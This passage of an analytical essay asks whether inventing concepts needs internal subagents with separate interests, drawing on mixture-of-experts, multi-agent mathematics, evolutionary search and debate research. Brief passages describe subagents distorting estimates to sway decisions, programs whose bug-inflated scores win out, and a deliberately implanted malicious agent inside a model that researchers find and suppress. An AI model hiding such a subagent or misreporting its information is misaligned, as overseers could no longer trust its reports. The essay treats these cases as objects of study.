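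Herbst and colleagues also tested 12 models for 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code. Single neurons inside experts matched single concepts more closely than neurons in dense models did, especially in models that run a small fraction of their experts. Dividing a network into parts may therefore help keep its concepts distinct, and this benefit wouldn't require the parts to have separate rewards.

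The router can only use distinctions that the model already represents. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that the router multiplies a token's numbers by fixed weights, so tokens with similar numbers get similar scores. At the first layer, the word "apple" goes to much the same experts in an everyday sentence as in one about programming. The overlap is smaller at later layers, once the model has taken in more of the context. If a model represented mass and weight by the same numbers, its router couldn't send them to different experts until training the whole network had created that distinction.

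Neurons specialize by subject, but this specialization doesn't follow the boundaries between experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each kind of text, such as medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of their selected neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% expected by chance. The neurons for one subject were spread over many experts, most of which were also used for other subjects. Some experts, though, held more than their share of these neurons and received more of that subject's tokens.

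This result helps explain why the other studies seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues also found that multiple-choice questions and ordinary passages on the same subject shared only about 35% of their most important neurons, which is another reason to be careful with findings based on exam questions. If a language model does contain subagents, each one is more likely to consist of neurons in many experts than to be a single expert.

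### Experts in reinforcement learning

Larger networks often perform worse in reinforcement learning, and early results suggested that experts could solve this problem. In *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024) tested this on Rainbow, a program that learns to play Atari games from the images on the screen. Making one layer of its network eight times as wide lowered its performance over 20 games by about 40%. When they replaced that layer with experts, going from one expert to eight raised performance by 20%. Every expert ran on every image and received weighted averages of all the image's tokens. A version that sent each token to only one expert didn't keep improving as they added experts.

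The new design also changed the format of the input. Rainbow's first layers turn an image into a grid, with a list of features for each position. The standard program flattens the grid into one long list, but the version with experts treats each position as a separate token. For example, a grid of 100 positions with 32 features each would become 100 tokens of 32 numbers instead of a single list of 3,200 numbers.

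In *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL* (2024), Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested these changes separately. One enlarged expert did about as well as several smaller ones, and switching to tokens improved a simpler version of Rainbow that had no experts. Scrambling the grid before dividing it into tokens hurt performance, so the tokens probably help by preserving the layout of the image. Letting each expert process more tokens should make specialization less necessary, but it changed little. The researchers concluded that most of the experts were redundant.

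The finding that one large expert is enough held across 60 Atari games, but not for DQN, an older program. One large expert did not significantly improve DQN, though even four experts had helped it only a little. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that changing the formula for DQN's training error raised its scores by about the same factor whether it had one expert or eight.

The first experiment could easily have been mistaken for evidence that several learners are better than one. Any experiment that adds subagents to an agent will need similar checks, because adding them may also change what information the agent gets or how it learns.

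Experts can still be useful when they have learned different things. *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) combines experts based on each one's prior strength and confidence as well as the current input. Its method may be the kind of algorithm Wyeth expected to exist, which draws on several models without making them compete.

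### What would count as bargaining

Wyeth was wrong about the cost of mixture-of-experts models, but they still support his broader point that successful AI systems don't look like coalitions. Although these models contain multiple experts, no expert has a reward of its own that it could increase by misreporting information.

An expert that gets more tokens also gets more training, so a defender of Ngo could reply that experts do compete for tokens. But the loss doesn't reward an expert for getting them. If a change to an expert attracted more tokens but made the model's predictions worse, further training would tend to reverse it.

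*CMoE* (2026) comes closer to giving experts separate interests. It describes a controller for humanoid robots that blends the movements its experts propose. Each expert has its own critic, a network that evaluates only that expert. But if all the critics estimate the same reward, the experts still share one objective.

A language model could also develop subagents that its designers never planned, either across many experts or in the conversation-like reasoning that some models write out. The studies of specialization might not reveal such subagents, because they mostly measured which inputs experts respond to, while bargaining would show up in what different parts favor.

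Researchers would first look for groups of experts or neurons with persistent, opposed effects on a model's choices. Suppose a model handles refunds for a shop. Suppressing one group of experts makes it refuse more refunds, and suppressing another makes it grant more, across many kinds of customers and goods. Suppressing other groups that receive just as many tokens has neither effect. This would suggest bargaining but not establish it, because a car's brake and accelerator also have opposed effects and both serve the driver.

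The evidence would be stronger if the groups distorted information. Researchers could train a probe, a simple program that reads information from a network's internal activity, to find each group's estimate of the chance that a customer is lying. Suppose both estimates are accurate when the model only describes the customer, but when it must decide whether to give a refund, the group that favors refunds produces an estimate that is too low and the group that opposes them produces one that is too high. If this pattern lasted through further training and also appeared in other decisions, it would be hard to explain without parts that have interests of their own.

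## How AI systems have produced new concepts and proofs

Some language models now do original mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 open problems, all from one unreleased model. OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of these results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If that is right, and inventing concepts does take a coalition in practice, then for most of these results the coalition would have to be something inside the model that works like a team.

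OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of the 4,000. The model solved special cases of another 27%. Complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs.

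The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, which is far too little for a team of thousands of agents. But OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs, and what looks like a single agent from the outside could still pursue several approaches in parallel and criticize its own drafts.

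### Which results needed a new concept

The best candidate is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The problem is like seating wedding guests at numbered tables under rules that each link two guests, so that either guest's table determines the other's. If some seating obeys every rule, it is easy to find. Once one guest is seated, the rules determine the table of everyone connected to that guest, so you only have to try one guest from each connected group at each table. The conjecture is that when the best seating obeys, say, 99% of the rules, and there are enough tables, finding a seating that obeys even 1% of them is NP-hard, which means that almost nobody expects a computer to do it efficiently.

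Proofs in this field usually rely on a code, a way of writing out an answer at such length that a few random spot checks can catch a mistake. The traditional one is the long code. For example, the long code for which of three tables a guest has goes through the eight three-bit strings from 000 to 111 and copies the first bit of each for table 1, the second for table 2 or the third for table 3. Table 2 gives 00110011. A noise test picks one of the strings at random, flips each of its bits with a small probability, and checks whether the entries for the old and new strings match. A genuine record fails only if the flips include the bit it copies, while a record that mixed many bits would fail more often.

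In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and called it a crazy recursive construction. The proof does not use the long code or its compressed version, the short code.

This is probably concept invention, though not in the strictest sense. The model could always have defined the code in ordinary mathematical language, just as DreamCoder's original language could already express a sorting program. It gained a definition that it could use to finish a proof. Moshkovitz suspects that another proof exists using the half space code, which she considers natural, so the conjecture may not have required a new code.

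The proof also may not have come from a single agent. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumors of the proof had reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the unique games conjecture, by September 11. Earlier that month, OpenAI had run large teams of agents on the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list of open questions, and on a few other important problems, possibly including unique games.

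Other results in the release look more like new uses of old ideas. One proof shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. It includes a new sieve (a method for counting numbers of a certain kind), but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This result didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure either. Another proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck trying to define the whole numbers inside the fractions with a particular kind of formula, and the model found a proof that doesn't need that definition.

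An earlier OpenAI result shows that recombining old ideas can disprove a conjecture that had stood for decades. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says the key ideas came from algebraic number theory, which studies factorization in number systems larger than the whole numbers. Erdős's own construction already used one such system, the Gaussian integers, which include a square root of −1. Quanta Magazine called the disproof innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people substantially improved it within weeks.

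Most of these results don't clearly show concept invention, but a few probably do, and some of the work behind them came from single agents on modest budgets. This counts against the claim that any agent with limited computation needs separate subagents to invent concepts. The evidence would be stronger in a more open-ended domain, because here people had already chosen the problems and stated them precisely, and mathematics has an unusually reliable test of success.

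### Teams that proved theorems

OpenAI used a team of about 10,000 agents for its most famous result, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents found one that breaks down when a smooth outside force acts on it. The flow is a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit in a finite time, while its energy stays finite.

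OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other. It asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. After nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used its coding agent, Codex, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on. The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started.

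The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion tokens. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they seem to have spent most of their effort thinking alone. If 10,000 agents did nearly all of the work, each used about 13 million tokens, which is similar to the token budget of a single-agent result in October. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

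The groups with opposite tasks are the closest thing here to parts with separate interests. A single mathematician who came to expect a breakdown might stop trying to prove smoothness, while a group assigned to prove it would continue. But a group gained nothing by misleading the others, since a false proof would fail the Lean check. OpenAI also made the decision to move agents to Navier–Stokes itself, without any bargaining between the groups. The arrangement resembles a unitary agent that makes sure to try several hypotheses seriously.

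Google DeepMind has disclosed more about how its agents criticize each other. In December 2026, the company and the number theorist Carlo Pagano published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this fails in many larger number systems. If we include √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians measure this failure with a finite group called the class group, whose elements add together much like hours on a clock.

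Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted in 1984 how often class groups have certain features. One prediction concerns the number of elements *x* in a class group for which 5*x* = 0, meaning that five copies of *x* add up to zero. Zero always qualifies, so the count is at least 1. For number systems built from the square root of a negative number, they predicted that this count averages exactly 2. *Recent Progress around Cohen-Lenstra Heuristics* (Ellenberg, June 2026) described proofs of their conjectures as still largely out of reach.

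DeepMind's system, Cogentic, replaced the condition 5*x* = 0 with two simpler conditions on pairs of elements, 2*x* = *y* and 2*y* = −*x*. Together these describe the same elements *x*, because they give 4*x* = 2*y* = −*x*, and so 5*x* = 0. Each new condition adds or subtracts only three elements, as does 3*x* = 0, which Davenport and Heilbronn had dealt with in 1971. Cogentic still had to count points in an awkward seven-dimensional space, and it used ergodic theory, the study of how moving systems behave on average, to show that the errors in the count cancel. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that ergodic theory is rarely used in that area of number theory.

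*谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how the system works. In each round, an orchestrator splits the problem into several directions, which provers explore in parallel. One set of reviewers then looks for errors in each draft, while another compares the round's drafts for shared blind spots. Both assume that every step is wrong and every citation is fake until they see proof. When a draft fails, the system permanently records the dead ends and any intermediate results that survive a second check. The orchestrator may not hold mathematical opinions or favor an approach.

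Some of this resembles what Ngo wants. A reviewer can block a step without knowing what is wrong with it, because the prover has to show that the step is right. But this only applies to steps that a proof must justify. The description mentions no way for a reviewer to act on a mere feeling that a whole approach will fail, like the one Carla had about her kitchen. It also mentions no separate rewards. If reviewers were rewarded for each fault they reported, they would have a reason to invent faults, and the system would need one of Ngo's incentive-compatible procedures. Without such rewards, it is closer to one researcher who checks their own work very strictly.

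Pagano worked out the main idea only after Cogentic had a complete proof. He then generalized Cogentic's trick with *x* and *y* to any odd prime, using a structure he calls a relation lattice. He gave this method to the agents, who used it to find a new proof of the 1971 result and to show that the size of the class group is divisible by 3 in a positive proportion of cases. A second DeepMind system, Aletheia2, used the method to improve the best known bound for the prime 7. Pagano's relation lattice is a better example of a reusable new concept than Cogentic's original trick.

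Neither company has published a comparison between its team and a single agent using the same model and amount of computation. Results from different projects can't replace that comparison. Aletheia2's predecessor, Aletheia, repeatedly wrote, checked and revised its own solutions. Google DeepMind (2026) tried it on 700 open problems from a database of Erdős's conjectures and reported autonomous solutions to four open questions. OpenAI's single agent had a much higher success rate in October, but it used a newer model and worked on different problems.

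Teams of agents also help with very long tasks. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic used 1,000 agents and a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the agents needed to translate concepts into Lean, not invent them.

### Evolving populations of programs

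AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for solutions by repeatedly modifying programs from a population. Suppose the task is to place 26 circles inside a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. AlphaEvolve shows a Gemini model a program that already does fairly well, along with some other good programs, and the model suggests changes to the code. AlphaEvolve then runs the new program, scores the arrangement it produces and stores the result for later rounds to build on. According to Google's *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative*, researchers tried the system on more than 50 open problems and improved the best known solution in 20% of them.

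If AlphaEvolve kept only its best program, its candidates could soon become minor variations on a single idea. Suppose program A scores 2.60 and can't be improved, while program B scores 2.50 but would reach 2.63 after several changes. A search that always starts from the highest-scoring program will never develop program B. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps some groups of programs on separate "islands" and saves good programs of different kinds. FunSearch, its 2023 predecessor, also deleted the weaker half of its islands every four hours and restarted each from the best program on a surviving island.

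The AlphaEvolve researchers tested the system without evolution by giving the model the same starting program every time. Results were clearly worse on both finding faster ways to multiply matrices and a sphere-packing problem. But this change removes both the system's variety and its ability to build on earlier successes. A search that keeps improving one program would also beat starting from the same program every time.

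ShinkaEvolve, a 2025 successor from Sakana AI, offers a better test. Its developers compared two ways of choosing which program to build on in the circle problem. One always chose the best program. The other chose at random, favoring good programs and those with few descendants, and it did better. Rejecting new programs that were too similar to existing ones also helped. Both results are evidence that maintaining variety helps, at least on this problem.

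Other work suggests that the evolutionary machinery may matter less than it appears. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni et al., 2026) compares evolutionary systems with simpler methods, such as asking a model for many independent programs and keeping the best. The simpler methods matched or beat the evolutionary systems at improving mathematical bounds, designing AI agents and entering machine learning competitions. For the mathematical problems, the way people set up the search and the knowledge they put in the prompt affected the results more than evolution did. For packing circles in a square, for example, a prompt that suggests a suitable optimization method might help more than dividing the programs into a hundred separately evolving populations.

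Learning can also replace much of the population. *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, another 2026 paper, describes a system that keeps training a single model on the problem it is trying to solve, with rewards that favor one excellent solution over many decent ones. The system slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's result for an Erdős problem about overlapping sets. It keeps some variety, because it stores earlier solutions and chooses which to build on, but all the solutions train the same model, which has a single reward.

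The programs in these systems come closer to having separate interests than the experts in a language model, because each survives on its own score. If a bug inflated one program's score, its descendants could replace the others. Selection can therefore favor something like misreporting, even though no program intends it. But the programs don't negotiate, and they don't help decide which of them the system keeps. Ngo's proposal requires parts that influence the decision, which evolutionary search can do without because it needs only varied programs and a way to score them.

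### Several voices in one model

A defender of Ngo could still suspect that a single agent contains a coalition. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and it often reads like an argument, with a proposal in one sentence and an objection in the next. Junsol Kim and colleagues set out to measure this in their 2026 paper *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*.

Researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models. They used another language model to look for conversation-like behavior in the answers, such as asking and answering questions, changing perspective, disagreeing and reconciling different views. The reasoning models did these things more often, even after the researchers allowed for their longer answers. The apparent voices in the reasoning models' answers also differed more in personality and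 expertise.

To test whether the conversation helps, the researchers changed a smaller reasoning model's internal activity while it worked on Countdown number puzzles, such as using arithmetic to make 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 7 + 5 − 2). They used a tool that splits this activity into recognizable features, and strengthened one that was active when a speaker in a conversation expressed surprise or realization, as in "Oh!" Strengthening the feature raised the share of puzzles the model solved from 27.1% to 54.8%.

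This shows that something connected with surprise improves the model's reasoning, but not that a second voice does. A person working alone also says "Oh!" when they notice a mistake, so strengthening the feature may just make the model check its work more often.

To test where the habit comes from, the researchers rewarded a small model for solving Countdown puzzles in the required format, with no reward for conversation. As the model improved, its output contained more self-questioning and changes of perspective. In a second experiment, they first trained one copy of the model on solutions written as dialogues and another on solutions to the same problems written as monologues. They then trained both copies on the puzzles with the same reward. After 40 steps of this puzzle training, the copy trained on dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, and the other solved about 28%.

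Wyeth predicted that further optimization would turn subagents into gears, but here it produced more apparent disagreement, which is a small point in Ngo's favor. However, the reward that encouraged this disagreement went to the whole model for a correct answer. Suppose one voice proposes multiplying 5 by 7 and another objects that 35 is too large. The first voice loses nothing if the model drops its suggestion, so it has no reason to misreport 5 × 7 as 24. By the misreporting test, these voices are not separate interests but are more like the doctor's hypotheses about a fever, written as a conversation.

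The case would be different if a voice kept the same goal across many problems and distorted the facts to achieve it. Researchers could look for this with probes, as with groups of experts. They would also need to check that the voice affects the answer, since a model can write out an argument that has little to do with how it reaches its answer.

Researchers can also deliberately train a model to debate internally. The 2026 paper *Latent Agents* describes a two-stage method. A model first learns to write out a whole debate between several agents, and is then rewarded for reaching the answer with less and less text. The resulting model matched or beat debates between separate models while writing far fewer words. A single model can apparently gain most of the benefit of a debate, much as a single image network can learn most of what an ensemble has learned.

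Traces of the debaters remained in the model. The researchers found directions in its internal activity that corresponded to individual agents, and strengthening a direction made the model reason more like that agent. When they trained in a malicious agent, they could suppress it using the same method. So a network can contain something like a hidden subagent that researchers can find and control, which answers the objection that hidden subagents can't be tested for. But these researchers put the agents there on purpose. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such agents, or that they would bargain.

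### Groups and single models at equal computation

A group of agents usually gets more attempts than one agent, and more attempts help even if the agents never communicate. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time, and its errors are independent. If five copies answer and the group takes the majority answer, it is right about 68% of the time. With 15 copies, this rises to about 79%.

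To measure what interaction contributes, researchers have to compare a debate with an alternative that uses just as much computation. If five copies of a model debate for three rounds, giving 15 answers in total, and end up right 75% of the time, they might do 15 percentage points better than one copy but 4 points worse than a vote among 15 separate answers. Voting helps less than this in practice, because real copies of a model often make the same mistakes.

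In the 2025 paper *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li compared debate among AI models with voting alone. In a typical debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. On seven sets of questions, the vote alone accounted for most of the improvement that earlier researchers had credited to debate.

They also offered a mathematical explanation. In their model of debate, agents become more confident in whatever answers they hear, right or wrong. Suppose two agents are each 60% confident in the right answer. When one listens to the other, it has a 60% chance of hearing the right answer, which raises its confidence to 70%, and a 40% chance of hearing a wrong one, which lowers it to 45%. Its average confidence stays at 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%. Individual debates can go well or badly, but debating doesn't improve the expected result.

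This depends on agents being equally open to right and wrong answers. A good proof is often easier to recognize than to find, so an agent that checks arguments should give more weight to correct ones. Choi and colleagues found that debate improved when they biased the updates towards correct answers. Cogentic's reviewers can be useful for the same reason, since they look for errors rather than just counting how many provers agree.

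Debates between different models might work better than debates between copies of one model, because different models are less likely to share mistakes. But a weak model's answers can also make a strong model's answers worse. In the 2025 paper *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li and colleagues compared combining answers from several models with combining repeated answers from the best one. Using only the best model scored 6.6 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. In this case, the loss of quality from including other models outweighed the benefit of variety.

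For longer tasks that require tools, whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends on how the work can be divided. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a 2025 paper by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, task and structure, using the same tools and similar token budgets. On a financial task, where different agents could look into sales, costs and competitors at the same time, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task, where each step depended on the previous ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

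Communication used up tokens that the teams needed for reasoning. If ten agents share 100,000 tokens and use 40,000 for messages, each has only 6,000 left to think with, and none of them sees the whole plan. Mistakes multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members never checked each other, compared with 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. Once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task by itself, adding others tended to help little or make things worse.

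Developing a new concept may be more like the planning task than the financial one. Someone trying to separate mass from weight has to consider many facts about falling, lifting and pushing together, and dividing those facts among specialists could hide the pattern that makes the distinction useful. But a team can try many possible distinctions in parallel, which helps when a search has few promising leads. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes groups did roughly this, working separately for long periods and occasionally exchanging results.

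In a 2026 study, Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams of agents the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. The single agents matched or beat the teams. The study also gives a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. When one agent summarizes its work for another, the summary can lose information but can't add any, so an agent that can see all the original work should have an advantage.

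Tran and Kiela assume in their argument that the single agent makes good use of everything it can see. A model with a very long record of its own work may overlook parts of it, and they expect teams to become competitive in that case because each member has less to keep track of. This would be a good reason for an agent with limited computation to divide its work among several parts, though none of these comparisons gave the parts different goals.

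## Evidence from people, scientific communities and organisms

In most of the experiments on AI systems, the parts shared one objective, but the parts of a scientific community or an organism can work against each other. Scientists compete for jobs, and a cancer cell multiplies at the expense of its body.

### Asking the same person twice

If you ask someone what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later ask again, you will often get two different answers. In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found that the average of the two tends to be more accurate than either. They asked eight such questions. Among 255 people who guessed again straight away, the average had a squared error about 8% lower than the first guess. Among another 173 who guessed again three weeks later, it was about 18% lower. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring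 the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 471 students in the immediate group and 140 in the delayed group. They found reductions of 8% and 10%, so averaging helped again, but the benefit of waiting was less clear.

Psychologists call the gain in accuracy from averaging one person's guesses the wisdom of the inner crowd. Despite the name, the usual explanation doesn't involve subagents with their own interests. A person's knowledge is compatible with a range of answers, and each guess is a random draw from that range. Averaging two guesses cancels some of the random error, much as averaging does in an ensemble of models.

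Averaging one person's guesses can't remove a mistake that affects all of them. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analyses 1.2 million guesses from competitions at a Dutch casino chain, where visitors estimated the number of small objects in a container shaped like a champagne glass. After allowing for learning, guesses varied about twice as much between people as within one person. Suppose lasting differences between people contribute 2 units of squared error and random variation in each person's guesses contributes 1, and ignore any mistake that everyone shares. A single guess then has an average squared error of 3. Averaging many guesses from the same person can remove only the random part, so the error never falls below 2. Averaging one guess from each of two people halves both parts, which leaves 1.5.

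Averaging two guesses should help more if the second draws on different knowledge. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. About half later just guessed again, and averaging their two guesses improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. The others had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again from that perspective. For them, averaging improved accuracy by 4.1 points. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's would have improved accuracy by 7.1 points.

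Later studies suggest that such methods are fragile. Herzog and Hertwig told students to consider whether their first guess was too high or too low. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) ran nine studies with 8,465 people and found that making people answer this question made them more likely to give a second guess that was more extreme than the first, in the same direction. This reduced or even reversed the benefit of averaging unless the right answer was extreme. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) tested several methods on 285 people who estimated facts about animals, such as how long a red fox lives. Whatever the method, the average beat the first guess only 52% to 54% of the time.

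The method most like consulting a subagent is to imagine how a friend who often disagrees with you would answer. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2022) reported that this helped in experiments with 6,425 adults. A commentary, *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, attributed the result to a statistical analysis that didn't properly allow for differences between questions. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2025) reported three more experiments, with 2,884 people, and concluded that the method helps with hard questions but makes answers to easy ones worse. Suppose the right answer is 50 and the imaginary friend guesses 70. If your first guess was 20, averaging the two gives 45, which is much closer.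 If it was 48, the average is 59, which is further away.

This gives Ngo some support, since an agent in an unfamiliar domain faces mostly hard questions. But the person who imagines the friend only wants an accurate answer, so the disagreement doesn't come from a conflict of interests.

Practice can also remove the benefit of averaging one's own guesses. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) had people estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people were much more accurate and gave nearly the same answer every time, so averaging their own guesses no longer helped, though averaging guesses from different people still did. Averaging one's own guesses is therefore useful for some judgments but not necessary for good ones, at least on a task this simple.

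### How children learn what "seven" means

In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues that children who learn to count acquire a concept they previously could not represent.

On Carey's account, infants have two ways of representing number. One tracks individual objects exactly, but only up to three or four. The other represents larger collections, but only approximately. At six months, for example, infants can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12. Neither system can represent exactly seven.

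Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what most of the words mean. If you ask a child at this stage for three toys, you will probably get a handful. Over the next year or more, the child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three", often with months between them. Then the child notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object. If this holds for the whole list, "seven" must mean one more than "six".

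The child has connected two representations, a memorized list of words and an exact sense of small sets. Carey thinks that children connect the larger number words to their approximate sense of number only later. None of this requires parts with interests, since the system that tracks objects can't gain anything by representing two toys as three.

Carey's own research also suggests that the two early systems don't compete for control. In an experiment she ran with Lisa Feigenson and Marc Hauser, infants of 10 and 12 months watched an adult put crackers into two containers, then crawled to one. They usually chose three crackers over two, but chose at random between four and two. Their approximate sense of number should have been precise enough to distinguish four from two, yet it didn't guide their choice when the exact system reached its limit. If the two systems had been bidding against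 each other, as in the auction for actions, we might expect the approximate one to have won.

Carey's account supports keeping representations that don't translate into each other, a practice Ngo and Wyeth both accept. It is less clear why children draw the right conclusion from the pattern in the first few numbers. Lance Rips and other critics of Carey have pointed out that what children know about these numbers also fits a list that loops back to its start, like the hours on a clock. Adding bargaining parts wouldn't solve this problem, because the parts would have the same limited evidence.

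If Carey is right, children can acquire number concepts without bargaining, so bargaining isn't always necessary. But children get a great deal of help, since adults teach them the list of number words. The people who first developed those words had no list to learn, and they may have needed something that children don't.

### Rival theories in a research community

A community can keep several theories under consideration even when each member believes only one. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has used computer models to argue that communities sometimes do this better when their members communicate less.

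*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains Zollman's model with doctors who must choose between two drugs. Suppose they all know that the old drug cures 50% of patients, but not whether the new one cures 60% or 40%. The true rate is 60%. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug looks better and updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. Prescribing the old drug teaches them nothing about the new one.

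In a simple example, six doctors are arranged in a circle, each 70% confident that a new drug is better. Each gives it to ten patients. One unlucky doctor cures two, and the other five doctors cure five each. Five cures out of ten are equally likely whether the drug's true rate is 60% or 40%, so those results don't change anyone's confidence. Two cures out of ten are about 11 times as likely if the rate is 40%, so anyone who hears of this result drops from 70% confidence to about 17%.

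If all six doctors share their results with one another, they all switch to the old drug. Nobody tests the new one again, so the community never discovers its mistake. If each doctor hears only from the two neighbors in the circle, the unlucky doctor and those two neighbors switch, while the other three keep prescribing the new drug, which cures six patients in ten on average. After two typical batches of results from the colleague on the other side, each of the two neighbors is back at 51% and starts prescribing the new drug again. The unlucky doctor then begins to hear good results too.

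Zollman found the same pattern in simulated groups of three to ten members. Well-connected groups agreed sooner, but sparsely connected ones were more likely to agree on the truth. Rosenstock and colleagues showed that this result depends heavily on the simulation's settings. In Zollman's simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. In groups of ten whose members each made 1,000 trials per round, raising the better option's success rate to 51% cut the advantage of sparse communication to less than 2%, and raising it to 52.5% or more eliminated the advantage.

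Larger groups also benefited less from sparse communication. With 100 members and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups found the better option in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. Groups arranged in a circle found it every time, but took an average of 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication helps only when learning is especially difficult, because the community is small, it collects little data at a time, and the theories are hard to tell apart.

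An agent trying to invent a concept might well be in that position, so their reply doesn't make the model irrelevant to Ngo. But they also point out better remedies than ignoring good data. Members could keep testing both theories or demand more evidence before giving one up. A unitary agent could do either by setting aside some of its time for an approach that currently looks worse.

The doctors in the model also share a goal and report their results honestly. They differ only in what they have seen, so they can hold different hypotheses but have no competing interests. Rosenstock and colleagues cite work by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner that adds biased members who only want to win others over to their own view. Better-connected communities do better in that version, which weakens the argument for keeping parts separate when some of them have an agenda, at least in that model.

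Scientists have separate interests because they have their own careers, and this can help the community as a whole. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that ambition can spread scientists across rival approaches. Suppose nine scientists are working on a problem. Method A has an 80% chance of working and method B has a 40% chance, however many people use each. If everyone chooses A, the community has an 80% chance of success. Suppose instead that each method that works earns a prize, which its users share equally. With six people on A and three on B, each scientist expects about 13% of a prize, and anyone who switched would expect less. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is then 88%.

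This model fits Ngo's view better than Zollman's does, because in it the separate rewards produce the diversity. But a director who only wanted the problem solved could assign three people to B. Separate rewards are most useful when no director knows enough to do this, or when scientists can ignore the director. They also give scientists a reason to exaggerate their findings.

Scientific communities show that competition can help discovery, but not that an individual scientist needs similar competition inside their head. The parts of one mind may have nothing like a scientist's career, and they have separate rewards only if evolution or training has given them some.

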